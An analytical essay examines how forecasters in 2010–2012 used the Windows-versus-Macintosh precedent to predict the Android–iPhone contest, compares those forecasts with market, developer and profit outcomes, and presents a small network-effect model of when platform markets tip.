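# Historical comparisons as forecasts of technology markets: Android, the iPhone and the contest between open and closed platforms

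## What a comparison with an earlier technology claims

People who forecast technology markets often reason by historical comparison, or analogy. They claim that a new case will end as an earlier one did because the two are alike in stated respects. The best-known example in computing dates from around 2011. Apple had sold the iPhone since 2007, and Google was giving away Android, a rival operating system that many phone makers put on their handsets. In the 1990s, Microsoft's Windows had run on most personal computers while Apple's Macintosh had a small share of the market, and many observers expected the same result in phones.

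People who made this comparison claimed that Android was to the iPhone as Windows was to the Macintosh. Critics shortened the claim to "iPhone : Android :: Mac : PC", as in Pixel Envy's *Apple, Open, and Learning From History*. The Economist (2012) was more careful, writing that it was too early to name a winner but that Android "could play the role of Microsoft's Windows".

That line has four parts. The source case is the personal computer market of the 1980s and 1990s, and the target case is the smartphone market. The third part is the set of features the two markets share. In both, Apple made the device and its software together and charged a high price, while a rival supplied software to many competing manufacturers, whose products were cheaper and sold in larger numbers. The fourth part is the outcome carried over from source to target. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Cannot Handle More Than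 5-Percent* made this outcome explicit when it asked whether Apple would "once again" drop below 5% of its core market.

Similarity between an earlier technology and a later one supports a forecast of the same outcome only if the shared features caused that outcome in the earlier case and nothing new in the later one is strong enough to prevent it. The comparison doesn't state either condition.

The comparison also doesn't settle which company or product plays which role. BetaNews' *iPhone cannot win the smartphone wars* used the same PC history to argue against the iPhone, but expected Nokia's Symbian, an older smartphone system, to stay dominant. AppleInsider's editorial *Apple's iOS is the new Windows* reversed the roles. It compared iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to Windows, and Samsung, a maker of Android phones, to the old Apple, an early manufacturer that survived in a small and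 less profitable niche. All of these versions rest on real similarities, so a forecaster needs another reason to prefer one of them.

### The vocabulary

A *platform* is a product, such as an operating system, on which other firms build products for the same users. In *The Rhymes of Tech History*, Battelle (2026) recalls hundreds of software companies competing on Windows and the Macintosh, with word processors such as WordPerfect and spreadsheets such as Lotus 1-2-3.

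A *platform shift* happens when an industry's new development moves to a new kind of platform. In *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) counts one every ten to fifteen years: mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. A strong position on the old platform may be worth little on the new one. Nokia, Palm, Microsoft and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, had all worked on smartphones since the late 1990s, but none of them managed the transition that the iPhone forced on them, as Evans (2020) points out in *How to lose a monopoly*. In *The end of the beginning*, Evans (2012) estimates that Microsoft's share of sales of all connected devices fell from around 90% at the start of 2009 to perhaps 30% at the end of 2012. This happened because people were buying phones and tablets, and had little to do with the Macintosh.

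A *network effect* is the gain to each user of a product when more people use it or build for it. Belleflamme and Peitz give the simple example of a telephone service, which becomes more valuable as more people join the network. An operating system has this effect through its software, because developers favor systems with many users and users favor systems with many programs. *Tipping* occurs when network effects give one platform almost the whole market. *Multi-homing*, using or building for more than one platform at once, makes tipping less likely, because a developer who sells the same app on Android and the iPhone gives users less reason to leave either.

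*Market structure* means how many firms survive in a market and how they divide its users, revenue and profit. An *S-curve* describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as sales of a new device often do.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases of the same kind, and a *base rate* is the share of them that ended in a given way. For example, the reference class could be every operating system that has ranked second in its market, and the base rate could be the share still on sale ten years later. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. This bias can distort judgments of both the earlier case and the forecast based on it, making Windows's victory look inevitable and the forecasters of 2011 look foolish because the iPhone survived.

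### The Macintosh and Windows

IBM launched its PC in mid-1981, and about eighteen months later Compaq announced a machine that could run the same software. By the time Apple announced the Macintosh in January 1984, the clones had a head start. Microsoft licensed its operating system, DOS, to both IBM and its imitators, and later added Windows, which gave those machines a graphical interface of the kind the Macintosh had made popular. The AppleInsider editorial stresses that Windows 95 was a cheap way for people who already owned a DOS computer to get most of what a Macintosh offered. The world then had about 250 million PCs, while Macs numbered in the low tens of millions. Developers wrote for the larger group, which drew in more users, and in *United States v. Microsoft* the court treated this feedback as a barrier that kept rival operating systems out. The Macintosh survived, but it spent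 most of the 1990s near or below 5% of the market.

### Several kinds of openness

The usual explanation of this history was that the open platform had beaten the closed one. Other firms may use an open platform, change it or build it into their own products, while the owner of a closed platform keeps those rights. An owner can also grant some of these rights and withhold others. *Opening Platforms* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) distinguishes four roles around a platform: end users, the developers of add-on products, the providers through whom users get access (here, the device makers), and the sponsors who develop the underlying technology. Each role can be open or closed. Around 2012, the products in the comparison stood as follows.

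| | iOS | Android | Windows (PC) | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Buyers of Apple's phones and tablets | Buyers of any maker's Android device | Owners of any compatible PC | Buyers of Apple's computers |
| Who may develop for it | Developers who pay Apple $99 a year and pass its review | Any developer; Google's own store charges $25 once | Any developer | Any developer |
| Who may manufacture devices | Apple | Any manufacturer | Any manufacturer with a Microsoft licence | Apple, apart from a few licensed clones in the 1990s |
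| Who may redesign it | Apple | Anyone, starting from the code Google publishes | Microsoft | Apple |

Windows and Android match in the third row of the table and differ in the fourth. If openness explains Windows' success in the 1990s, it must have been openness to manufacturers, since nobody outside Microsoft could redesign Windows. The comparison then rests on a specific mechanism, in which many makers of near-identical machines compete on price, the cheap machines bring in users, and the users bring in developers. The difference in the fourth row matters because Microsoft could charge for every licensed copy of Windows, while a phone maker could use Android's code without Google's services. Evans estimated in 2012 that between a quarter and a third of Android's users were in China and cut off from all Google services. Android's market share therefore didn't benefit Google as directly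 as Windows' share benefited Microsoft.

Experts have not agreed on the labels either. Kaiser (2011), in *Are “Closed Systems” an Antitrust Problem?*, notes that the legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Tim Wu call Windows open, while the Free Software Foundation calls it closed. Zittrain also counts the Macintosh as open, but Wu does not. Wu called the iPhone closed after outside developers had written more than 300,000 applications for it. Salminen and Teixeira (2014), in *Fool's gold?*, applied the four roles to the phone makers' app stores and rated Apple's open to developers. They rated all the stores closed to end users, because an app bought for one system will not run on another. If a forecaster writes "open wins" without naming the role, readers cannot tell which past cases support the claim.

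A closed platform is not always at a disadvantage. Kaiser argues that rules that keep out poor contributions can make a platform more competitive. Salminen and Teixeira cite Atari, a leading maker of game consoles in the early 1980s, which could not stop outside developers from flooding the market with bad games. Buyers who could not tell good games from bad eventually gave up on the console.

### Patterns, questions and the wrong lesson

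Evans argued in *On Apple, Android and Openness* that "open" is not a synonym for "better" and that openness had little to do with the Macintosh's defeat, contrary to the usual explanation. His own account, in *Apple, open and learning from history*, starts with companies, which bought roughly 75% of the PCs sold in the 1990s. They ordered 500 or 5,000 identical machines, compared four vendors on price for the same specification, and cared little about design or ease of use because most employees ran only one or two programs. Home buyers wanted whatever ran the software they used at work. Apple had no shops where it could show them an alternative, and an interface was hard to demonstrate in a television advertisement.

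Most of this was reversed in the phone market. Individuals chose their own phones, partly for their design. Apple now had shops and an advertising budget, and mobile operators' handset subsidies hid part of the iPhone's price. The AppleInsider editorial adds that nobody could buy Android in a box and install it on an old BlackBerry, as PC owners had done with Windows 95 on their computers.

Evans made this argument while the contest was still running, which counts in its favour. But the PC market had dozens of features and only one outcome, so we cannot tell from its history whether corporate buyers, cheap clones or the stock of DOS programs decided that outcome. One item on Evans's list, that Apple was stronger in apps and would probably stay so, was also itself a forecast.

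Evans explains his view of how to use history most fully in an interview recorded in February 2022, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans*. He compares technology to a biologist's fruit flies because its generations pass quickly, so there are patterns to study, and he says it is "tremendously useful" to ask what happened last time. But people can draw the wrong lesson, as they did when they applied the Macintosh's fate to the iPhone. He compares them to the Bolsheviks, who studied failed revolutions, concluded that the danger was a successful general who might become another Bonaparte, and so watched Trotsky and ignored Stalin. He sees the same risk in the belief that software companies will do to carmakers what the iPhone did to Nokia. He says that might happen, and that the hard part is working out which lesson applies.

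He offers no rule for doing so in the interview. The closest thing to one is in Evans's essay *Not even wrong*, which argues that "people laughed at the aeroplane too" is a worthless argument because people also laughed at plenty of things that failed. He compares the Wright brothers' first aircraft with the Bell Rocket Belt of the 1960s. Both looked like toys. The aircraft had an obvious path to improvement, and Blériot flew the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel a second, and half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes of it. Engineers knew this at the time, so the judgement does not depend on hindsight. Evans thinks a forecast needs a theory of what would have to change, and that a precedent cannot replace it. He was harsher about precedents in 2012 than in 2022, writing that in so young an industry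 drawing parallels was "more misleading than helpful".

Some researchers on forecasting method conclude from this kind of failure that people should use more history, and use it by rule. On this view, the mistake in 2011 was to rely on a single case, chosen because it was famous, and to judge its similarity by impression instead of measuring it. A motor insurer assesses a new customer by counting how many drivers of that kind had accidents, not by finding the one past driver who is most like them. Forecasters of technology could similarly count outcomes in a reference class of past cases. They could also use structured analogies, a procedure in which experts list several past cases, rate their similarity to the new one and derive a forecast from how they ended. Researchers have tested that procedure against unaided judgement. If it works, forecasters can use history to estimate probabilities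 as well as to raise questions.

The disagreement is largely about whether enough similar cases exist. Evans's list contains five platform shifts, and the fifth is unfinished. A forecaster who wants more cases must include products that resemble smartphones less, such as game consoles and video recorders. But one of Evans's observations supports counting cases. He points out in his 2026 slides that people forget how many ideas failed in each earlier shift, among them web portals and WAP, an early system for putting web pages on phones. Cases recalled from memory will therefore include too many successes, and a systematic search is the obvious way to correct this.

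### The winner, the survivors, the profit and the date

"Android will beat the iPhone" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

A comparison with an earlier technology may claim that Android will have the most users. Even this claim depends on how the forecaster defines the market. Evans (2014), in *How many ecosystems?*, saw signs that Android had already won in Spain, but argued that the number of Android users in Indonesia gave a bank in the United States or a supermarket in Britain no reason to drop its iPhone app.

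How many platforms will survive is a separate prediction. The Economist's general rule was that a young computing market fights until "one or two standards emerge", and one and two are very different results for Apple. Battelle remembers the PC market as a contest between two players, a David and a Goliath, so the PC market can be cited as a precedent for either number. Survival may also depend more on absolute size than on share. Evans calculated that iOS had 650 million active devices in 2014, more than twice the number of PCs in the world in 1995, and added that there was no precedent for a minority platform of that size. A share too small to keep developers interested in the Macintosh might be enough for a phone.

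Profit can go to a firm that loses on share. At the end of 2010 Don Dodge, who worked with developers at Google, predicted that Android would win the battle for market share and that Apple would make the bigger profits, as reported by Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Apple vs. Android*. To judge a forecast like that, one needs to know who the customers are and what they spend. Evans's figures for the year to mid-2014 show how far this can diverge from a count of devices: Apple paid developers about $10 billion and Google about $5 billion, although Google had close to twice as many active devices. (Google's figure leaves out China, and Apple's does not.)

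A precedent about who wins is also almost no help in predicting when. Car phones were on sale in the late 1940s, but Evans argues in a companion essay, also called *Not even wrong*, that nobody could then have worked towards a pocket version, because it required both the computer industry and new ways of sharing radio spectrum. By the late 1970s engineers had enough of both to begin. Experts can get even the order of events wrong. In 1964 the research organisation RAND polled specialists on the future of automation. According to Evans in *Asking the wrong questions*, they expected household robots and automatic doctors by 1990, but thought that sending a newspaper to the home by fax might take until 2020. The one-line comparison between Android and Windows gave no date, so a forecaster who expects Android to crush the iPhone can always reply that it has not happened yet.

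## What was forecast for Android and the iPhone, and what happened

Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst who ran the news site Business Insider, was the loudest advocate of the Windows comparison, according to his colleague Jay Yarow, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Henry Blodget was wrong* (2014). In early January 2010 Blodget published an article headlined "Hey, Apple, wake up, it's happening again". He thought Apple was repeating its mistake of the 1990s by insisting "on selling fully integrated hardware and software devices", a phrase that Marketplace's *Will Apple repeat historical mistake against Google?* (2010) quoted that week. He saw cheap, widely distributed software as the alternative.

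### Blodget's chain of reasoning

His best-known article followed in April 2011, with a headline that called the iPhone "dead in water". The market research firm comScore had just reported that 33% of US smartphone users had Android, 29% had RIM's BlackBerry and 25% had the iPhone in the three months to February. Android's share had risen seven percentage points in three months, while Apple's had barely grown.

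In *Why Apple investors shouldn't sweat Android*, Zaky (2011) quotes the reasoning Blodget gave with these figures. Blodget wrote that technology platform markets tend to settle on a single dominant platform. As that platform becomes more dominant, it becomes more valuable and harder to dislodge, so developers put more of their effort into it. Building on other platforms becomes less rewarding, and developers gradually stop. The technology blogger John Gruber (2012) reprinted another passage from Blodget's article, which said that the quality of the two products was irrelevant, that the important thing was which one everyone else used, and that Apple's fans should therefore be "scared to death".

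The comScore survey supported only the first step in this chain, the claim that Android was pulling ahead. It did not cover what developers were doing or what Apple was earning. For the later steps, each of which could fail even if the one before it held, Blodget relied on the history of earlier platform markets, above all the PC market.

*Why Apple Should Fear Android*, in The Daily Beast, reported that Blodget also disagreed with those who expected Apple to prosper with fewer users. He called it wishful thinking that Apple could sustain its profit growth as a premium brand. He argued that there weren't that many premium buyers and that the gap between the newest iPhone and the newest Android phones was closing. He also wrote that more developers were already working on Android than on the iPhone's system.

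### Wilson, Schmidt and Christensen

In late 2010, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson advised the almost 40 internet companies his firm had invested in to write software for "Android first and iPhone second". He gave this advice in *Where Should Mobile Developers Focus?*, a post on his blog, AVC. He thought BlackBerry owners who wanted a keyboard were moving to Android phones that had one. T-Mobile was selling an Android phone for $30 at a time when only one US mobile subscriber in four had a smartphone. Microsoft and Palm were also losing customers, who could have bought iPhones but had not.

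None of those reasons required the iPhone to lose users, and Wilson did not predict that it would. He expected the market to split between the two companies, with Android having more users and Apple "the better business in terms of revenues and profits". Yet in AVC's *Android (continued)* (April 2011), he wrote that phones would go much the way of Windows and the Macintosh, "with Android in the role of Windows". When a reader suggested that Android might leave no room for anyone else, Wilson replied that Apple could hold a minority share because it had an integrated strategy. Blodget made the same comparison that month to mean that Apple would decline, whereas Wilson meant only that it would be smaller than Android.

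Wilson's advice to developers assumed that apps would mostly be free. His readers objected that iPhone owners paid for apps and Android owners mostly didn't. He answered that he couldn't think of one company in his portfolio that charged for its app, that few websites charged either, and that phones would end up with the economics of the web. If apps are free, a developer cares mainly about the number of users and builds first for the platform that has the most.

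Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, made the same prediction and said when it would come true. At the LeWeb conference in Paris in December 2011, someone in the audience asked him why the best apps, such as Flipboard and Instagram, came out on the iPhone first. According to Scobleizer (2011), the blog of the technology writer Robert Scoble, Schmidt replied that the question was fair at the time, but that in six months "you'll say the opposite", because "applications vendors are driven by volume" and Google's open approach favoured volume. He then hedged a little, saying that developers would want to build for Android "and perhaps even first", although he had already said that the order would reverse.

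Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, made two predictions that people often confuse. In a BusinessWeek interview in June 2007, just before the iPhone went on sale, he said his theory predicted that it would fail. Apple was offering a better version of what Nokia already sold, and in the other industries he had studied, established firms usually beat such challengers. His later worry was closer to Blodget's. He argued that products designed as a whole by one company tend to lead while the technology is immature, then lose to products that many suppliers assemble from standard parts. In phones, Android was the standard part. Both forecasts came from a theory based on many industries rather than the Macintosh alone. They contradict each other on one point, since the first has Nokia beating Apple and the second has both losing to the manufacturers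 of Android phones.

### The numbers for 2015

Most of these predictions gave no figures, but the research firms IDC and Gartner both published numerical forecasts within the same few weeks of 2011. MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* (2011) reprinted IDC's table, and Mackie (2011), in *Gartner*, reported Gartner's figures. The outcome column below shows IDC's own estimate from late 2015, as given in PhoneArena's *Android handsets expected to have 81.2% of the global market* (2015).

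| Share of world smartphone sales | 2011, as IDC expected that March | 2015, IDC's forecast | 2015, Gartner's forecast | 2015, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 39.5% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft's systems | 5.5% | 20.9% | 19.5% | 2.2% |
| iPhone | 15.7% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 15.8% |

IDC's forecast of market share was off by 36 percentage points for Android and 19 for Microsoft, but was within half a point for the iPhone. IDC also expected BlackBerry to keep 13.7% of the market. Gartner (2016) put BlackBerry's share at 0.2% in the last quarter of 2015.

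Both firms wrongly assumed that Nokia's customers would follow it to Microsoft's Windows Phone, which Nokia had agreed in February 2011 to put on its handsets in place of Symbian. Some journalists doubted this at once. Redmondmag's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011) quoted Larry Dignan of ZDNet, who pointed out that Nokia would have few Windows phones to sell before 2012 and that customers who left in the meantime might not return. Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, accepted IDC's figures for 2011 but had no idea where it had found those for 2015, in a market whose leader had not existed three years earlier.

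Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, expected Android and the iPhone to lead the market but underestimated their combined share. Weintraub (2011), in *Why Android will not suffer from Verizon's iPhone*, quotes Munster's long-term estimate of about 40% for Android and 25% for the iPhone, which left 35% for other platforms, but those platforms held only 3% by 2015.

Android won more of the market than any of these forecasters had expected, and the iPhone's share stayed the same. IDC deserves only modest credit for its accuracy on the iPhone, because its forecast amounted to assuming that Apple's share would not change, and it was badly wrong about Apple's competitors.

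### The people who rejected the comparison

Gruber (2010) answered Blodget within days. He recalled that commentators had spent years predicting that cheaper rivals would overtake the iPod, Apple's music player, as they had the Macintosh, because Apple kept too much control. Nine years after its launch, the iPod still had 70% of its market, according to Asymco, the blog of the analyst Horace Dediu. A forecaster in 2010 thus had two precedents from Apple's history that supported opposite forecasts, and Blodget used the older one. Others drew on the same PC history but assigned the companies different roles. That same week, Above the Crowd's *Android or iPhone?* (2010) quoted Kathryn Huberty of Morgan Stanley, who thought Apple was trying to become "the Microsoft of the smartphone market".

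Gruber wrote that the comparison "has no legs", because the market for phone systems looked almost nothing like the PC market of the 1980s. He also pointed out that Blodget never explained what Apple should do instead, and ridiculed the obvious alternative, licensing the iPhone's software to other manufacturers. His last and weakest argument was that the comparison was stupid if only because iPhone sales were still growing fast. Fast growth is poor evidence of safety when the whole market is growing fast. BlackBerry's sales had grown every year too, and within five years BlackBerry had almost vanished.

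Gruber's (2011) reply to Wilson was more useful because it could be tested against events. He asked who had followed Wilson's advice to build for Android first and succeeded. He predicted that six months later Wilson would be repeating the advice and the list of successes would still be negligible. Daring Fireball's *On the Argument That Android Is Taking Over* (2011) quoted another critic, Jon-Erik Storm, who challenged Blodget's general rule by pointing out that three game consoles shared one market and several web browsers shared another.

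Andy Zaky, who wrote for investors, thought platform share was the wrong measure. Google made no phones, so its share could rise just because another manufacturer had adopted Android. If RIM put Android on every BlackBerry, he wrote, Android's share would jump even if BlackBerry sales were falling because customers disliked the new software. Zaky preferred to compare a phone maker's sales growth with that of the whole market. In the last quarter of 2010, Apple's phone sales grew 87% while the market grew 70%. He expected the iPhone to bring in about $48 billion in 2011, against $27 billion for all of Google.

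That argument works for investors but less well for developers. In Zaky's example, a developer who writes for Android would gain all of RIM's customers, whatever they thought of the software, and Blodget's argument depends on developers. Zaky also predicted that Apple's shares would reach $500 before the end of 2011, and they reached it in February 2012. He wrote that investors could start to worry once iPhone sales grew more slowly than the market. In the last quarter of 2015, iPhone sales fell by 4% from a year earlier while the market grew by 10%, on Gartner's figures, and no collapse followed. Zaky was right about the outcome, but his warning sign would have misled anyone who relied on it.

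Other critics objected that the comScore figures covered only phones, although the iPod touch and the iPad ran the same apps as the iPhone. Engadget's *"iPhone dead in water," claims Business Insider* estimated the number of devices on each platform. The iPhone had a quarter of the 69.5 million smartphones, or about 17 million, and Android had a third, or about 23 million. Apple sold roughly one iPod touch for every three iPhones, which added another 6 million devices, and there were also a few million iPads. Apple was therefore probably still level or ahead in the number of devices that could run its apps, which was the count that mattered to developers. Dediu, quoted in Elmer-DeWitt's (2011) *Apple's iPhone 'dead in the water'?*, observed that Blodget had chosen to look at share of the installed base of phone platforms in one country. Apple had meanwhile sold 113% more iPhones than in the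 same quarter a year before.

In December 2010, Evans gave the best account of why the precedent of the PC market, with its corporate buyers and identical machines, didn't apply to phones. He expected the big story of the coming year to be Android phones for under $200 or even $100, and he correctly saw that Apple would struggle to make one without spoiling the product. He concluded that the phone market, unlike the PC market, was not winner-takes-all. Even if Android took half of the handsets in rich countries, he wrote, that "won't stop Apple taking 5% or 10% and raking in cash".

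That range is close to the Macintosh's share, which is odd in an essay that rejects the mechanism of that precedent. It is a share of all handsets, most of which were not smartphones then, so the forecast was less pessimistic than it looks now. Evans was right about the structure of the market and the profits, but too cautious about Apple's share, which was higher than his range in the rich countries he was writing about.

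### Android won the units

The forecast of unit share was right, and the inferences that Blodget and others drew from it were wrong.

Android's share of world smartphone sales kept rising after 2015, reaching 84.8% in 2016, according to Gartner (2017). Apple has since regained some share, selling about one in five of the world's smartphones in 2025. Anyone who predicted in 2011 that far more people would use Android than the iPhone has been right for fifteen years.

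The forecast failed even on share in the United States, the market that Blodget's figures described. It seemed right at first, as by October 2011 comScore had Android at 46% of US smartphone users and Apple at 28%. But Apple was also growing there, and iPhones are now more than half of the smartphones Americans use. Android did come to lead worldwide, so the US survey would have been a better guide to the world market than to the US one.

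Worldwide, Android took share mainly from Symbian, BlackBerry and Microsoft's systems. Between IDC's estimates for 2011 and 2015, Android's share rose by about 42 points, and those systems together lost almost as much. The iPhone's share changed by a tenth of a point, while the market grew to several times its earlier size. Engadget had suggested in 2011 that Android was growing at the expense of other smartphone makers and of ordinary phones.

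### Developers and money stayed with Apple

Blodget's chain depended on developers following users. The analytics firm Flurry could track which platform developers chose, because companies set up its software several weeks before they released an app. Farago (2011), in *App Developers Bet on iOS over Android this Holiday Season*, counted about 50,000 new projects during 2011. Android's share of them fell from more than a third at the start of the year to about a quarter at the end, while its share of US smartphone users rose from 33% to 46% over much the same months. Flurry's data covered only its own customers, whose apps made up about a quarter of downloads from the two stores, and 2011 was a good year for Apple launches. Even so, developers were moving towards the iPhone while users were moving towards Android, which is the opposite of what the chain predicts. The data also goes against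 Blodget's statement that more developers were already working on Android than on iOS, since Flurry found iOS ahead throughout 2011 and even further ahead in earlier years.

Peter Farago, who wrote up the figures for Flurry, thought payment was the main cause. Unlike Google, Apple made every new customer link a credit card or gift card to an account, so in principle every iPhone owner could buy an app with one tap. Engadget put Apple's share of all mobile transactions in 2010 at 83%, but noted that until that September people in only nine countries could buy Android apps. Part of Apple's lead was therefore temporary. It had narrowed to about two to one by the year to mid-2014, measured by the payments to developers that Evans compiled. People still spend far more in Apple's store than in Google's.

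Scoble gave other reasons why Schmidt would be wrong. New apps spread among enthusiasts, and the enthusiasts, investors and journalists who launched them nearly all carried iPhones. The head of Path, a social network, told him that 80% of its users were on iOS. Scoble's evidence came mostly from conferences and parties, and he acknowledged exceptions. A sports app called Thuuz had about 65% of its users on Android, and its publicist was telling clients to build for both platforms.

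Schmidt's six months ended in June 2012. The journalist MG Siegler found that developers still built for the iPhone first, and MacDailyNews' *Eric Schmidt, where are those iOS slaying Android exclusive apps* (2012) reprinted his findings. But support for Android was improving. Flipboard, the app the questioner in Paris had named, was in private testing for one Samsung phone. This pattern lasted. By August 2013 Wilson had stopped telling developers to put Android first. In AVC's *Android and iOS* he wrote that they "have to build for both", which was good for start-ups because neither platform's owner dominated.

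The network effect worked against the smaller platforms much as Blodget had described. Scoble wrote in 2011 that he knew no developers who were starting out on BlackBerry, and that the only people he had seen with Windows phones at LeWeb were Microsoft staff and developers Microsoft had paid. Those platforms lost their developers and then almost all of their users. The iPhone had enough customers, spending enough money, that developers kept writing for it alongside Android.

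More than two years after Blodget's article, Wilson, one of Android's best-known backers, and Evans, one of the comparison's best critics, both took seriously the risk that developers would favor Android. In the same 2013 post, Wilson reported that Evans now thought Apple was in a dangerous position because developers might begin to build first for the larger market. Wilson worried that Android "could run the table" and hoped Apple would release an iPhone for under $200. Apple kept its developers without a phone at that price.

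The world had far more premium buyers than Blodget thought. Apple sold 39 million iPhones in 2010, by Zaky's count, and almost 226 million in 2015, according to Digital News Asia's *Smartphone sales growth slowest since 2008, iPhone declines for first time*. In November 2013 Blodget was still telling Apple's fans to admit that the company was "blowing it", as Elmer-DeWitt (2013) reported in *Business Insider’s Henry Blodget*. Two months later Yarow publicly disagreed with him. The iPhone alone had brought in $19.5 billion in the September quarter, more than the entire revenue of Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

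Apple has continued to earn most of the profits from smartphones. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, puts its share at "a bit under all of the total profits" of the smartphone era. He also gives it a bit under half of the units, which is far too high for the world as a whole and fits only richer markets. Google has done well too, because Android carries its search engine to billions of people, but its money comes from advertisers rather than phone buyers. Anyone forecasting which company would earn the most from handsets would have done better to ignore the comparison with Windows. Microsoft had made the most widely used system and also earned most of the money, but in phones Google made the most widely used system and Apple earned most of the money.

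Christensen's predictions were no more accurate. Apple beat Nokia with a better phone, which was unlikely under his theory. Manufacturers using a standard system took most of the sales, as he later feared, but their phones did not reduce the iPhone to a niche product. His theory depends on customers eventually no longer paying for improvements, but enough phone buyers have kept paying for the design and experience that Evans had stressed.

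### How open the two platforms are now

The iPhone has also become more open to developers since 2011, mostly because of judges and legislators, and more so in Europe than elsewhere. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Apple has had to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from rival stores since March 2024. In the United States, a judge ruled in April 2025 that Apple had defied an earlier order to let developers point customers to other ways of paying. Apple still makes all the devices and controls the system.

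Google also lost in court. In December 2023 a San Francisco jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. The case pushed Android towards openness, but Google has also tightened its control. In 2025 it moved Android's development fully in-house, so outsiders see new code only when Google releases it. In 2011 any developer could give an Android user an app without asking Google, but in August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on certified Android devices in the normal way, even from outside its store. The requirement was due to start in the first countries in September 2026.

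These changes make "open" and "closed" less accurate descriptions of the two products than they were when Blodget and Wilson wrote. They also show the relevance of a part of the PC precedent that the forecasters of 2011 mostly overlooked, the US government's 1998 lawsuit against Microsoft over the way it protected Windows. Forecasters who considered that case might have expected legal action against whoever controlled the phone platforms. They could not have predicted from it that there would be two defendants, or that one would be the company with the smaller market share.

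### The comparison that held

Another comparison with the PC gave a much more accurate forecast for the phone market. IBM had built the PC and then lost control of the business to Microsoft, whose software ran on everyone's machines. This suggested that phone companies whose strength was hardware would lose to companies that owned a software platform. Nokia was the obvious candidate to lose. It sold more than twice as many phones as Samsung in 2007, and Thompson says it had the best supply chain and distribution network in the industry and good hardware at every price.

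Some people made forecasts of this kind before the outcome was known. In late 2010 Wilson wrote that RIM would struggle more every day and that he could hardly see how Palm would remain viable. In February 2011 Weintraub asked who would buy a Symbian phone now that Nokia was about to abandon the system, and expected Android to gain Symbian's customers. Both were right, but IDC and Gartner, which expected Nokia's hardware and distribution to lift Windows Phone into second place, were wrong by nearly 20 percentage points.

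People could check the mechanism behind this comparison while the contest was still open. Phone buyers had begun to choose a device for its apps, and Nokia and RIM had few good ones. Thompson argued in 2013 that a company could fix its own operating system but could not bring developers back by itself. He thinks Nokia should have adopted Android and competed on what it did well. That would have meant giving up its own platform, and he suspects that pride kept the company from doing so.

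Even so, "software beats hardware" is too broad a lesson. Samsung was a hardware company, and it prospered by copying the iPhone and taking its software from Google. Microsoft, the leading software company of the PC era, had sold a phone system since 2000 but failed along with Nokia. These cases support a narrower lesson, that a phone maker could not keep its own platform alive without developers, however good its factories were. Thompson himself warns that the success of Google and Samsung looks obvious only in retrospect. The Nokia name returned to smartphones a few years later, on Android handsets from a new company called HMD.

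## When one platform takes the market and when two survive

Android's lead in users helped drive BlackBerry and Windows Phone out of the market but left the iPhone's share almost unchanged. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why such a lead wins the whole market for some platforms but not for others. They start from network effects, which Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, observed in many products. In *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, Katz and Shapiro (1994) used the term "hardware/software" networks for markets, such as operating systems, where the effect works through compatible products. A small model shows which quantities determine whether a network effect is strong enough to outweigh everything else buyers care about.

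### A model with three numbers

Suppose that buyers choose between two platforms, A and B, and are evenly spaced along a line from the person who most prefers A to the person who most prefers B. The number *t* measures how strong these preferences are. The person at A's end would pay *t* to have A instead of B, the person at B's end would pay *t* to have B instead of A, and the person in the middle has no preference.

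Each platform also gives every user a network benefit of *b* times its market share, so a platform with 70% of buyers gives each of them 0.7*b*. Finally, platform A has an advantage *d* that everyone values equally, such as a lower price.

If A's share is *s*, its network benefit exceeds B's by *b*(2*s* − 1). The last buyer to choose A stands at position *s* in the line, and that buyer's taste for B is worth *t*(2*s* − 1). This buyer is indifferent when the two sides balance, so that *d* + *b*(2*s* − 1) = *t*(2*s* − 1). Solving for *s* gives, for any *b* below *t*,

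A's share = 1/2 + *d* / (2(*t* − *b*)), or the whole market if the formula gives more than 1.

With *t* = 1 and *d* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Network benefit *b* | A's share from its advantage alone | A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.9, with 60% of apps on both platforms | 60% | 66% |

The difference comes from feedback. A's advantage first raises its share to 10 percentage points above half the market. Those extra users make A more attractive, which brings in *b* times as many again, and so on. When *b* is 0.6, the gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and so on, which add up to only 25 points. When *b* is 0.9, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on. These would eventually add up to 100 points, but B has only 50 to lose, and A takes the last of them in the seventh round.

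Early in this process the three markets look almost the same. A has 60% in all three after the first round, and 63%, 66% or 69% after the second. A forecaster who sees only that A is ahead and gaining can't tell whether it will stop at 64% or take everything. The comScore survey that alarmed Blodget in 2011 was evidence of this kind.

A large final share doesn't prove tipping either. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes measuring tipping by comparing a market's expected concentration with what it would be without network effects. The same comparison can be applied to the table. When *b* is 0.6, A ends with 75%, but it would have had 60% without the network effect, which therefore accounts for 15 percentage points.

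The last row of the table adds multi-homing by assuming that 60% of apps exist on both platforms. Buyers get those apps whichever platform they choose, so only the other 40% can draw them to the larger one. This lowers *b* from 0.9 to 0.36 and A's share from 100% to 66%. The calculation assumes that shared apps are as valuable to buyers, on average, as the rest. If they are instead the most popular apps and provide 90% of the value buyers get from apps, *b* falls to 0.09 and A ends with 61%, barely more than it would have without any network effect.

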